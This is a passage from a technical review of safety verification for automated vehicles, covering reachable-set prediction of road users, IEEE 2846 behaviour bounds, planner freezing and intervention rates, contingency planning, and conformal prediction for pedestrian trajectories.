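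Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to large measurement errors or missing map data, but do not give the share. In the remaining cases, they write, a road user really did break an assumption. Some of the extreme values are clearly errors. Each revised acceleration limit is the measured value plus a margin of 0.5 m/s², so the software must have measured a vehicle accelerating at 14.6 m/s², about one and a half times what tyres can deliver. The map strongly affects the figure for cyclists. In one published scene, the software recorded a violation because a cyclist was riding next to the ego vehicle where the map had no bicycle lane.

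The pedestrian figures are harder to dismiss, although sensor error must account for some of them. In the group's 2018 recordings from a moving car, the speed error reached 1.5 m/s, enough to make someone walking at 1.4 m/s appear to run at 2.9 m/s. But people do run, and a healthy adult can easily accelerate at 2 m/s².

Koschi and Althoff conclude that their initial limits seem reasonable, because the mean revised values are only slightly higher. That is fair for vehicles and cyclists, but for pedestrians the mean revised acceleration limit is more than double the initial one, and the mean revised speed limit is 70% higher. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) concedes that the limits for pedestrians are "difficult to argue for".

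### Why a broken assumption is not always a miss

A person can exceed the acceleration limit and still stay inside the set, because the set allows for acceleration at the limit over the whole horizon. Suppose the limit is 1 m/s², and a pedestrian walks steadily at 1.4 m/s for half a second after the prediction, then accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.3 s and keeps the new speed. One second after the prediction, the pedestrian is 0.21 m ahead of where they would have been at constant speed, and the set reaches 0.5 m ahead. If the burst starts at the moment of prediction, the pedestrian is outside the set for about a second, by at most 9 cm. The margin for position error would often cover that.

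Koschi uses the same effect to argue for tighter limits. Experiments on human movement show peak accelerations far above the average, but the peaks are brief. He suggests that the average could serve as the limit if the prediction's time steps are long enough. This would be risky for someone standing right beside the car's path, because a few centimetres matter there.

Map errors also make the 31.07% a poor measure of how often cyclists leave their sets. If the map has no lane where a cyclist is riding, the software usually detects this as soon as it detects the cyclist. It then predicts without the lane rule from the start, so the cyclist has no earlier, smaller set to leave.

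The drives show how often measurements contradicted the assumptions, but not the coverage, because Koschi and Althoff don't report how many road users left their predicted sets. That count would be more informative than either of the earlier tests, since the route included junctions, cyclists and people who were not selected for walking steadily.

### Loosening an assumption after someone breaks it

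A revised numerical limit includes a margin so that the next small fluctuation doesn't break the limit again. This margin is 0.1 for the speeding factor. The software switches off the limit on engine power completely. It drops the ban on reversing only if the measured speed is below −1 m/s, because a stationary car often appears to roll backwards slightly.

The method relaxes its lane rules in stages. If a driver predicted to stay in one lane moves to the next, it allows lane changes. If the driver enters the oncoming lane, it allows all lanes. If the driver's position is still outside the predicted set, it drops the assumption that the driver stays on the road.

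This last step has large consequences because the models for the driving corridor, the turning circle, right of way and the safe gap all depend on the road user's position on the road. Without it, only the disc remains. For a cyclist with an acceleration limit of 3.5 m/s², the disc has a radius of almost 16 m after 3 s, wide enough to block an ordinary street. The unmapped cyclist's disc was one reason the planner found no safe trajectory in that scene.

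Loosening a limit works well for behaviour that lasts. If a jogger approaches a junction at 3 m/s, the software can measure this speed while the ego vehicle is still far away, and all later sets allow for it. Loosening cannot help with a sudden change, because by the time the sensors detect it, the vehicle may have committed to a plan that depended on the old limit.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1.1 m from the strip of road that the ego vehicle will cover. The car is 4.5 m long and travels at 10 m/s, and its front is 8 m short of the pedestrian, so it will be past in 1.25 s. If the set limits the pedestrian's acceleration to 1 m/s² and uses a body radius of 0.25 m, the pedestrian can reach only 1.03 m by then, and the plan passes the check. If the pedestrian instead starts running immediately, accelerating at 3 m/s², they will be in the car's path after 0.75 s, just before the car arrives.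 If the software needs 0.3 s to measure the acceleration and enlarge the set, the car is only 5 m away when the plan is found to be unsafe, and it needs 6.25 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². Unless it can swerve, it hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s.

Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode that reduces the severity of a collision once it has become unavoidable. They argue that this mode and fail-safe trajectories preserve legal safety even when someone violates the assumptions. But the violation here was an acceleration of 3 m/s², which breaks no traffic law.

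Some systems learn the limits from each driver instead of starting with a default. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) estimates a vehicle's possible accelerations from the lowest and highest values observed so far, and updates the estimate at every time step. This avoids needlessly large sets around calm drivers. However, a driver who has been cruising steadily has given no sign of how hard they can brake, so their first hard braking is more likely to fall outside the set.

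### Which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable?

No vehicle can prepare for everything, so the industry has tried to agree on what vehicles should prepare for. IEEE 2846, a standard issued in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, describes common traffic scenarios and lists, for each, a minimum set of assumptions that developers must make about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a human driver who sees a pedestrian beside the road would expect them to jump into it at any moment, or would rely on experience of what people usually do.

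For each scenario, the standard identifies the quantities that need a bound, such as the braking of a vehicle ahead or the sideways speed of a cyclist. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose and validate values for these bounds. According to IEEE, an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE's working group says the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

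Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, derived values for these bounds from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. The recordings contain almost three hours of weekday traffic, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for four of the standard's scenarios, and recorded how the people around the car moved. Certad and colleagues then took the highest value in each scenario as the bound. The table compares some of these values with Koschi and Althoff's default limits.

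| Scenario and quantity | Cases | Highest value in Aachen | Koschi and Althoff's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, speed | 1,464 | 8.24 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Same pedestrians, acceleration | 1,464 | 6.45 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Cyclist crossing, speed | 173 | 13.13 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| Cyclist crossing, braking | 173 | 4.54 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle, braking | 328 | 2.01 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

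The pedestrian values are again far above the default limits. A speed of 8.24 m/s is a sprint, though a tracking error or someone on a scooter could also explain it. Each value is a maximum, so a single person can set it, and the table does not show how many of the 1,464 pedestrians exceeded 2 m/s. A developer choosing a limit needs to know that share, particularly because whether behaviour counts as foreseeable under the standard depends on how often it occurs.

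For braking, the recorded maximum of 2.01 m/s² is misleadingly low. Cars can brake about four times as hard, but none of the 328 vehicles ahead had to brake hard. By the rule of three, up to 0.9% of such cases could exceed the maximum even on the same campus. Using this maximum in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would be dangerous. In the earlier example, with both cars at 10 m/s and the front car braking at up to 8 m/s², the formula required a gap of 10.9 m. With 2.01 m/s² instead, the required gap falls to zero. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS classes a situation as dangerous only if the distances along and across the lane are both too short. With a required gap of zero, RSS would never class following that car as dangerous, however close the ego vehicle came.

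The bounds also depend on how Certad and colleagues sorted the recordings into scenarios. In 4,416 cases where a car passed a pedestrian who was standing still or moving roughly parallel to it, the pedestrian's highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. But this scenario includes only people whose paths were not expected to cross the car's. Someone who turned and stepped into the road would belong to the crossing scenario, where speeds reached 8.24 m/s. When an automated vehicle passes a pedestrian on the pavement, it is not yet clear which scenario applies.

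## Do the sets make the vehicle too cautious, and can they be made smaller?

A set large enough to contain sudden behaviour also covers ground that people rarely enter. When several people are nearby, their sets can merge and block every plan. Critics therefore object that a vehicle that avoids the sets will often be unable to move.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds have the same difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010) call the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

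*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious predictions for the people nearby together cover every path. But a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. In a dense crowd, the gaps are often narrower than the robot, and people make room only when someone approaches. A planner that treats their trajectories as fixed never finds the gaps that would open for the robot. Smaller sets cannot prevent this kind of freezing. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* proposes predicting the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner can count on some cooperation.

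Growing sets can also block an ordinary street. Suppose two pedestrians stand still on opposite pavements of a one-way street 7 m wide, each 1 m back from the kerb, and an automated car 1.8 m wide drives down the middle. Under Koschi and Althoff's default limits for pedestrians, and ignoring traffic rules, the gap between the sets becomes narrower than the car after 2.7 s. A car at 10 m/s that is more than about 22 m away cannot get through before then, so a check of its whole plan would fail even though neither pedestrian has moved.

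### How much of the problem does replanning remove?

The vehicle only needs to verify a short piece of its plan followed by a fail-safe trajectory. While the car in the example is more than 22 m away, it can still stop before it reaches the pedestrians, so it may drive on. Each new measurement shows them still standing, and the new sets start small again. Once the car is within 22 m, it can pass before the gap closes, so it never has to slow down.

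People closer to the car's path do slow it down. Suppose someone stands at a distance g from the strip of road that the car will cover and can accelerate at up to a. Their set reaches the strip after √(2g/a). If the car can stop within that time, it will be stationary before the person could touch it, and a stationary car counts as safe. With a braking deceleration b and a delay δ, the car may therefore pass at

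v = b (√(2g/a) − δ).

For a = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and δ = 0.3 s, this speed is 4.5 m/s if the person stands 1 m from the strip, and 1.9 m/s if they stand 0.3 m from it. The car can therefore keep moving slowly past a packed pavement. It still has to stop for people standing in its path, even if they would step aside for a driver who edged forward.

### How often would the check have intervened?

Pek and Althoff measured how often their verifier would interfere in real traffic, using the 2019 drives near Munich. A human drove, and for safety reasons the researchers ran the checks on the recordings afterwards. They treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory and searched for a 5 s fail-safe trajectory to follow it.

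The reported results come from the drive with the most interventions of the four. Of 6,157 checks, 101 (1.64%) failed. Every failure was examined by hand, and 47 were judged justified and 54 not.

| Reason for the failure | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
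| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Solver found no trajectory in a safe situation | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Without right-of-way rules, the software predicted that oncoming vehicles might turn across the ego vehicle's lane. All seven map failures came from one car that drove into a parking area. The software could no longer match the car to a road, so its prediction allowed the car to drive anywhere.

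A failure rate of 1.64% is low, but it measures failed checks rather than interventions. The drives took 23 minutes on average, so there was a check roughly every 0.22 s. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s, or about eight checks. The 54 unjustified failures must therefore come from at least seven interventions, about one every three minutes. Pek and Althoff calculate that the longest would have slowed the car by 30%, and they think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. But at the drives' average speed of 12.3 m/s, that would mean braking at about 2 m/s², which most passengers would probably feel.

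An automated planner could do better than these figures because it would not follow other cars as closely as the human did. But the human had the right of way on most of the route, so a route with more junctions could produce more false alarms. The classification is also open to dispute. The 18 failures caused by uncertainty count as justified because a verifier has to allow for what it cannot measure well, but a passenger would experience them as needless braking. Counting them as unjustified raises the unjustified total to 72 of 101. The car never executed any of these manoeuvres, so the study does not show how drivers behind it would have coped.

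Right-of-way data would remove the largest group of false alarms, but the vehicle would then rely on one more traffic rule.

### The acceleration limit behind the result

The intervention rate also depends on the maximum acceleration and braking assumed for other vehicles. Pek and Althoff list a limit of 5 m/s² for their driving experiments, whereas Koschi and Althoff used 8 m/s² to test their predictions on the same drives. The list has no separate values for the intervention study. Its speed cap of 13.9 m/s for other vehicles cannot have applied throughout that study, because parts of the route had a speed limit of 27.8 m/s. The acceleration limit may also have been different.

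A lower acceleration limit makes the sets smaller. After 2 s, the disc of reachable positions has a radius of 10 m with a limit of 5 m/s² and 16 m with a limit of 8 m/s². A lower limit also shortens the gap that the ego vehicle must keep from the car ahead. If both drive at 12.3 m/s and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, the required gap is 7.5 m with the lower limit and 13.1 m with the higher one. A human who follows at 10 m would therefore pass the check with the lower limit but fail it with the higher one. If the study did use 5 m/s², a limit of 8 m/s² would probably have produced more failures.

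But the smaller sets cover less. Cars can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. If the car ahead does so and the ego vehicle has kept a gap of only 7.5 m, the ego vehicle hits it at about 6.7 m/s. We therefore cannot say that one system achieves both the low intervention rate and the coverage measured with a limit of 8 m/s² until someone measures both with the same settings.

### Predicting from a recognized behaviour

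Engineers can shrink a set without losing coverage by removing ground that the person cannot reach, for example by using shorter time steps. Shrinking it any further means leaving out something the person might do.

One approach is to recognize what a pedestrian is doing and leave out motion that does not fit. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* combines this idea with data-driven reachability analysis, which infers the motion model from recordings instead of assuming one. The model has the form

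x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where x is the pedestrian's position at time step k, u is their velocity and w is a small bounded error. The matrices A and B are unknown, so the algorithm keeps every pair that is consistent with the recordings and computes a set that contains the motion under all of them.

The researchers cut recorded walks into short pieces and label each piece with a mode, such as crossing to the left, crossing straight ahead or not crossing. For a new pedestrian, the algorithm selects pieces with the same mode that start in the same place and have a heading within 45° of the pedestrian's. At each future time step, it calculates the average velocity in these pieces and the largest deviation from it, and allows every velocity within that deviation of the average. If the pedestrian is about to cross to the right, for example, the set can leave out the crossing straight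 ahead.

They tested this on recordings of a large junction in Tianjin, predicting up to 9 s ahead. For a pedestrian at one corner, the set for crossing to the right had about a fifth of the area of a baseline set that ignored modes, and for a pedestrian already on a crossing, the set had about a third. The baseline also ignored the pedestrian's heading, so recognizing the mode accounts for only part of the reduction.

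The smaller sets missed more people. At horizons beyond 3 s, they missed about 9% of true positions, while the baseline's miss rate levelled off at about 2%. The researchers had also removed data from people moving slower than 0.5 m/s, which excludes most people waiting at the kerb, who might suddenly start walking.

The sets provably contain the pedestrian's motion only if the mode is correct, the recordings are labelled correctly, and the selected pieces include the full range of velocities the pedestrian might use. In the 9% of cases where the sets missed the pedestrian, at least one of these conditions failed. A vehicle would also need a classifier to recognize the mode in advance, which the researchers leave to future work. Without a classifier, it could stay out of the sets for all possible modes. At the first corner, five modes were possible, and the average areas of their sets add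 up to 55% of the baseline. The combined set would therefore still be smaller than the baseline, but this precaution would not help if the recordings lacked the relevant behaviour.

Du, Huang and colleagues rely even more heavily on recognition in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2019). Their software keeps 600 simulated guesses about where a pedestrian is heading, divided among three goals, and reweights them as the pedestrian moves. It predicts one trajectory towards the most probable goal and uses reachability analysis to check whether the car could come too close. If the pedestrian has a different goal, the software checks the wrong trajectory.

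### Learning the limits from a driver's own motion

A vehicle can also estimate how a particular driver is steering and accelerating and assume that this will continue. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* does this without a map or training data. A filter estimates the other car's acceleration and the curvature of its path from its measured position and speed. The algorithm encloses the last five estimates, which cover about a second, in a small zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre point and adding a few fixed vectors, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. The algorithm enlarges the zonotope by a margin and treats every combination of acceleration and curvature in it as possible for the next 2 s.

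The set shrinks while the driver holds a steady course. It grows when the driver does something new, and shrinks again as older estimates drop out. In a simulated drive of 30 s, the algorithm made 150 predictions with ten time steps each, and 89.13% of the resulting 1,500 occupancy sets contained the car's position. Accuracy fell steeply with the horizon:

| Time ahead | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 2.0 s |
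|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that contained the car | 100% | 96.67% | 90.67% | 85.33% | 76.67% |

Most misses occurred when the car began or ended a turn. The researchers do not consider this critical, because a new prediction replaces the old one before the later time steps arrive. This is reasonable if the planner can always revise its plan, but a fail-safe trajectory must stay clear of other people until the ego vehicle has stopped, which takes 2.5 s from 10 m/s at 4 m/s². For that purpose the value at 2 s matters most, and by then nearly one set in four had missed.

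The sets contain the other car's motion only if its driver keeps to the recent range of steering and acceleration.

### Widening the set when a behaviour model fails

Confidence-aware prediction uses a model of what a person is trying to do and adjusts the set to how well the model has been working. Suppose the model expects a pedestrian to walk towards a crossing. It assigns each direction θ, measured from the direct route, a probability proportional to

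exp(β cos θ).

The number β measures confidence in the model. When β is large, nearly all the probability lies close to the direct route, and when it is zero, every direction is equally likely. The planner leaves out directions that are much less likely than the most likely one.

If the planner keeps every direction at least 5% as likely as the direct route, the set extends 46° to either side for β = 10 and 90° for β = 3. For β below about 1.5, it includes all directions. The vehicle updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule as it watches the pedestrian. Suppose it starts with 99% probability on β = 10 and 1% on β = 1. One step at right angles to the direct route is about 2,200 times as likely under β = 1, so the probability of β = 1 rises to 96% and the set grows to include every direction.

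This method reacts quickly and can distinguish people whom the model predicts well from those it predicts poorly. But the set expands to include the sideways direction only after the surprising step, so the guarantee covers only behaviour to which the model assigned enough probability at the time.

### Computing only the direction that matters

The direction-conditioned sets of Das and Ornik save time because the algorithm computes the set for only one of the possible motion models. To choose that model, it uses the support function of a set S in a direction d of length one,

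ρ(d) = max over x in S of d · x,

which gives the set's farthest extent in that direction, here towards the ego vehicle. The algorithm looks for a model with a large ρ(d) in two steps. It first chooses the matrix that describes how the vehicle's state evolves without new inputs, and then the matrix that describes the effect of steering and acceleration. Since it chooses them one after the other, it may miss the worst combination. In the reported directions, this costs at most 4.8% of the reach. The true loss may be smaller, because the full enclosure used for comparison can itself be too large.

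In a simulation with two other vehicles, the ego vehicle used the sets for planning and replanned every 0.4 s. Direction-conditioned sets for both vehicles took about 0.31 s to compute, within that period, while full sets would have taken 0.91 s. The ego vehicle made two detours and reached its goal. The speed advantage disappears if the planner needs more than two directions, because it has to repeat the computation for each one.

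Das and Ornik state that these sets do not enclose all possible motion. Away from the chosen direction, they can be much smaller than the full sets, which gives the ego vehicle more room. But a detour often leads through that extra room, for instance behind the other vehicle, which might still be there if it moved more slowly than the selected model allows. In the simulation, the planner added a margin of 0.28 m on all sides. This is more than the 0.09 m by which the sets fell short in the chosen direction, but Das and Ornik do not show that it is enough in other directions.

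The sets in the accuracy test also allowed acceleration to differ from the current estimate by only 0.48 m/s² and steering angle by only 6°, so a driver who brakes hard would leave even the full enclosure.

### Contingency planning

A planner can also drive less cautiously without shrinking the sets. Contingency planning computes two trajectories together, and both must begin with the same short piece. The nominal trajectory avoids only the most likely behaviour of other people, while the contingency trajectory avoids everything in their sets. The vehicle drives the shared piece and then plans again, so it can make progress based on the most likely behaviour and still be able to switch to the contingency trajectory.

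A fail-safe trajectory also provides an escape, but the verifier adds it after the planner has finished, and it starts as late as possible, so it can be abrupt. A contingency planner accounts for the escape when it chooses the shared piece, so it may slow down early to avoid a violent emergency manoeuvre.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines contingency planning with sets learned during the drive. For each nearby driver, the software keeps an ellipse containing the accelerations it has attributed to that driver so far. The ellipse starts deliberately small, at 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² sideways, and the software enlarges it to include any observed acceleration that falls outside. The planner plans 4 s ahead, and its two trajectories share the first 0.4 s.

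Yang and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated highway scene taken from recorded traffic. The ego vehicle approached at 20 m/s while another driver changed lanes, paused, and then suddenly moved over again in front of it. They varied the initial time gap from 4.5 to 5.5 s and ran each of the 11 settings three times. The table also shows peak sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

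| Planner | Collisions | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner, learned sets | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 3.13 m/s³ |
| Contingency planner, fixed sets (3 m/s²) | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 7.08 m/s³ |
| Same planner, constant-velocity predictions only | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 3.21 m/s³ |
| Single-trajectory planner, learned sets | 0% | 14.28 m/s | 10.23 m/s³ |
| Single-trajectory planner, constant-velocity predictions | 18.18% | 20.21 m/s | 3.83 m/s³ |

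With learned sets and a contingency trajectory, the vehicle was almost as fast as with the planners that ignored uncertainty, but it did not collide. It needed both to reach that speed. The single-trajectory planner with learned sets was the slowest of all, and the contingency planner with fixed sets was not much faster. Part of the difference between the single-trajectory and contingency planners may come from their different solvers.

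The planner had no collisions in 33 runs, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 8.7%, and all the runs were variations of one scene. The planner also avoided collisions when the sensor noise was stronger or had a different distribution, although ten times the normal noise reduced the mean speed to 15.9 m/s. The fixed sets in the comparison do not represent the physical worst case, because cars can brake more than twice as hard as 3 m/s².

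The planner is more cautious when the shared piece is longer. With up to ten shared time steps (0.8 s), the vehicle committed early to the efficient option. With 20 or more, it slowed down until the other driver's intention became clear, much as it would if it had to avoid the sets with a single trajectory.

The guarantee holds only while the other drivers stay inside their learned ellipses. The initial sideways limit of 0.1 m/s² lets a car drift about 0.8 m in 4 s, far less than the width of a lane. Apart from an allowance for measurement error, the set therefore excludes a lane change until the driver has begun one. In the highway scene, the other driver had already changed lanes once before the dangerous manoeuvre, so the planner had a chance to learn from it.

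The planners had less warning in a second simulation, where an oncoming car drove normally and then suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path at a junction without traffic lights. The contingency planner with learned sets avoided the car and stayed at least 0.55 m from other vehicles, while both planners that relied on constant-velocity predictions collided. The researchers also ran overtaking tests with model cars at one-tenth scale. When the other car swerved erratically, its learned set grew quickly and the ego vehicle left more room.

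Yang and colleagues note that the method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial data already include the most extreme accelerations. But because the ellipse never shrinks, a planner that started this way would keep the full worst-case set for the whole drive and lose most of the speed gained from learning.

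## How does conformal prediction attach a coverage rate to a forecast?

Sets based on learned limits or recognized behaviour are smaller than worst-case sets, but their designers find out only afterwards how many people move outside the sets. With conformal prediction, engineers choose the coverage first, say 95%, and recorded forecasting errors determine how large the set must be. The method works with any forecaster, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and does not assume that the errors are Gaussian.

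### From recorded errors to a radius

Full conformal prediction, the original version, retrains the forecaster for every outcome it considers, which takes far too much computation for trajectories. Engineers therefore use split conformal prediction, which trains the forecaster once:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into training data and calibration data, and train the forecaster on the training data only.
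2. Run the forecaster on each of the K calibration trajectories and compute a nonconformity score. The simplest score is the distance R = ‖y − ŷ‖ between the true position y and the forecast position ŷ, for instance 2 s ahead.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C.
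4. Draw a disc of radius C around the forecast position of the next pedestrian.

The disc then contains the pedestrian's true position with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the forecaster's errors on 19 calibration pedestrians, in metres, are 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.94. For 95% coverage, p = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the radius is the largest error, 0.94 m. For 90%, it is the 18th error, 0.68 m. For 96%, p would be 20, but there is no 20th error, so the radius is infinite.

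This works because of how the twentieth pedestrian's unknown error ranks among all 20 errors. If the order of the 20 people carries no information, each is equally likely to have the largest error. The twentieth pedestrian is outside the disc only if their error is the largest, which has probability 1/20. In general, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1. It is no larger than C if its rank is p or lower. This has probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which uses such discs to steer a robot that balances on a ball, notes that the argument relies only on this uniform rank. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Lindemann and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that, without ties, the coverage is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1).

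The uniform rank depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the K + 1 scores would not change their joint distribution. Independent recordings of the same kind of traffic meet this condition. Successive positions of one pedestrian are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before, so engineers treat a whole trajectory as a single case. Trajectories from the training data also break the condition, because the forecaster's errors on them tend to be smaller than on new trajectories. Recordings from a different kind of street can break it too.

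A poor forecaster gets the same coverage with larger discs. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a crude forecaster that assumes constant speed and heading on 49,787 trajectories from the nuScenes driving dataset. The 90th percentile of its error after 6 s was about 24 m. A disc of that radius covers about 1,800 m², too large an area to be of much use to a planner on an ordinary street.

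### How many recordings are enough?

The radius is finite only if the rank p is no larger than the number of scores K:

(K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K, which gives K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For 95% coverage the minimum is 19 recordings, for 99% it is 99, and for 99.99% it is 9,999.

These minimums are about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the calibration data. An engineer collects the data only once, and the 19 pedestrians might all happen to be steady walkers. When the radius is the largest of K errors, the probability that its true coverage falls short of 1 − δ is (1 − δ)^K, provided the errors have a continuous distribution. With 19 recordings, the true coverage has a 38% chance of being below 95% and a 14% chance of being below 90%. To be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage, an engineer who uses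 the largest error needs 59 recordings, which agrees with the rule of three.

With more data, the true coverage varies less from one calibration to the next. With 999 recordings, it is within about 1.4 percentage points of 95% in most calibrations. An engineer can also use a larger radius to be more confident of reaching the target. One formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues raises the rank of the error used as the radius, so that the coverage reaches its target with a chosen probability over the calibration data. With 1,000 recordings and a probability of 99%, meaning that one calibration in a hundred may fall short, the radius becomes the 982nd smallest error instead of the 951st.

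### From one moment to a whole trajectory

The simplest way to cover a pedestrian's whole trajectory is to calibrate each of its T time steps separately with a failure rate of δ/T. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is then at most the sum of the T failure rates, which is δ. This method needs many recordings. For 95% coverage over 20 steps, each step must reach 99.75% coverage, which raises the minimum number of recordings from 19 to 399.

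Engineers can avoid the division by giving each trajectory a single score, such as its largest error over all steps. If the largest error is below C, the error at every step is too, so one calibration covers the whole trajectory.

| Coverage of the whole trajectory | Minimum recordings, one score per trajectory | Minimum recordings, 20 steps calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 199 |
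| 95% | 19 | 399 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,999 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 19,999 |

The plain largest error has a drawback. Errors grow with time, so the last step usually determines the score, and the disc for the next eighth of a second becomes as large as the one for the end of the horizon. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore weight the steps:

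R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t. The disc at step t then has radius C/α_t, so a small weight for late steps gives them large discs and keeps the early ones small. An optimization program chooses the weights that make C as small as possible, with the weights adding up to 1. It must use separate recordings for this, because weights tuned to the calibration data would break exchangeability.

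In a test on simulated pedestrians, with 20 forecasts over 2.5 s and a target of 95%, the weighted score covered 95.58% of whole trajectories and the union bound 99.45%, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data. The union bound overshot because it adds up the error probabilities for each step as if errors never occurred together, but errors at neighbouring steps tend to. With only about 600 calibration trajectories, it also had to use the largest calibration error at every step.

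How much space this saves depends on the errors. If they are Gaussian, a 99.75% disc has twice the area of a 95% disc. A weighted score avoids nearly all of that increase when a person's error, relative to the usual error at each step, is the same at every step, and almost none of it when the errors at different steps are independent. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the saving is greater when a few errors are very large, because the union bound depends on the largest errors.

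The same method works for several people at once. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) takes the largest error over all time steps and all road users, so one radius covers everybody in the scene. Each calibration case is then a whole scene. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives a trajectory an infinite score if a required forecast is missing, so the missing forecast counts as a miss.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* also warns that its coverage applies only to the listed time steps, not the moments between them. With eight steps per second, a pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s can be up to 0.125 m from their position at the nearest step. Enlarging every disc by that amount extends the coverage to those moments, but it requires assuming a maximum speed, as reachability analysis does.

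### Putting the regions into a controller

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these discs into a model predictive controller. Such a controller plans a sequence of steering and acceleration commands by optimization, executes the first command, and then plans again with new measurements. For each pedestrian and each future step τ, the plan made at time t must satisfy

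‖x_τ − ŷ_τ|t‖ ≥ ε + C_τ|t,

where x_τ is the vehicle's planned position, ŷ_τ|t is the forecast made at time t, C_τ|t is its conformal radius, and ε is the required safety distance. If the forecast error is at most C_τ|t, the true distance is at least ε by the triangle inequality.

Their theorem for open-loop control, in which the vehicle executes the first plan to the end without looking again, follows directly. If the controller finds a plan for all T steps at the start, the vehicle keeps the safety distance at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem has these assumptions:

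- The calibration trajectories and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The vehicle's motion does not change how the pedestrians move. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true of a car that drives cautiously.
- The vehicle knows where everyone is now and moves as its mathematical model predicts.

A plan for the whole drive has to avoid the large discs at the end of the horizon, so it is often a long detour or does not exist. Replanning helps, but it changes the guarantee. In closed-loop control, the vehicle executes only the first command of each plan, so the proof uses only the disc for the next time step. It combines T of these one-step discs, each with a failure rate of δ/T. The discs further ahead do not affect the guaranteed probability, but they make it more likely that the vehicle can still find a safe plan later.

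The closed-loop theorem assumes that the controller finds a valid plan at every step, but the proof does not ensure this. With reachable sets, the vehicle can keep its last verified escape, because the new set for a given moment normally lies inside the old one. Conformal discs move with the forecast, so a new disc can extend beyond the old one. Suppose the disc for one moment has a radius of 0.94 m, and half a second later the new forecast for that moment is 0.5 m away with a radius of 0.70 m. The new disc extends 0.26 m beyond the old one, perhaps into the stored escape route. The old plan keeps the probability it had when the controller made it, but a vehicle that may fall back on any of its earlier plans needs a calibration that covers all of them together.

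The first experiment simulated a robot among three pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and a coverage target of 95%. The discs contained all three pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%, which again shows how cautious the union bound is. Replanning lowered the average penalty, which rises with speed and distance travelled, from 414 to 367.

In the second experiment, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. Each run lasted 30 s, and the controller replanned twice a second with a horizon of 5 s. Lindemann and colleagues used 1,500 calibration trajectories and again aimed for 95%. The car came closer than the safety distance in one of 100 runs. The one-step discs contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

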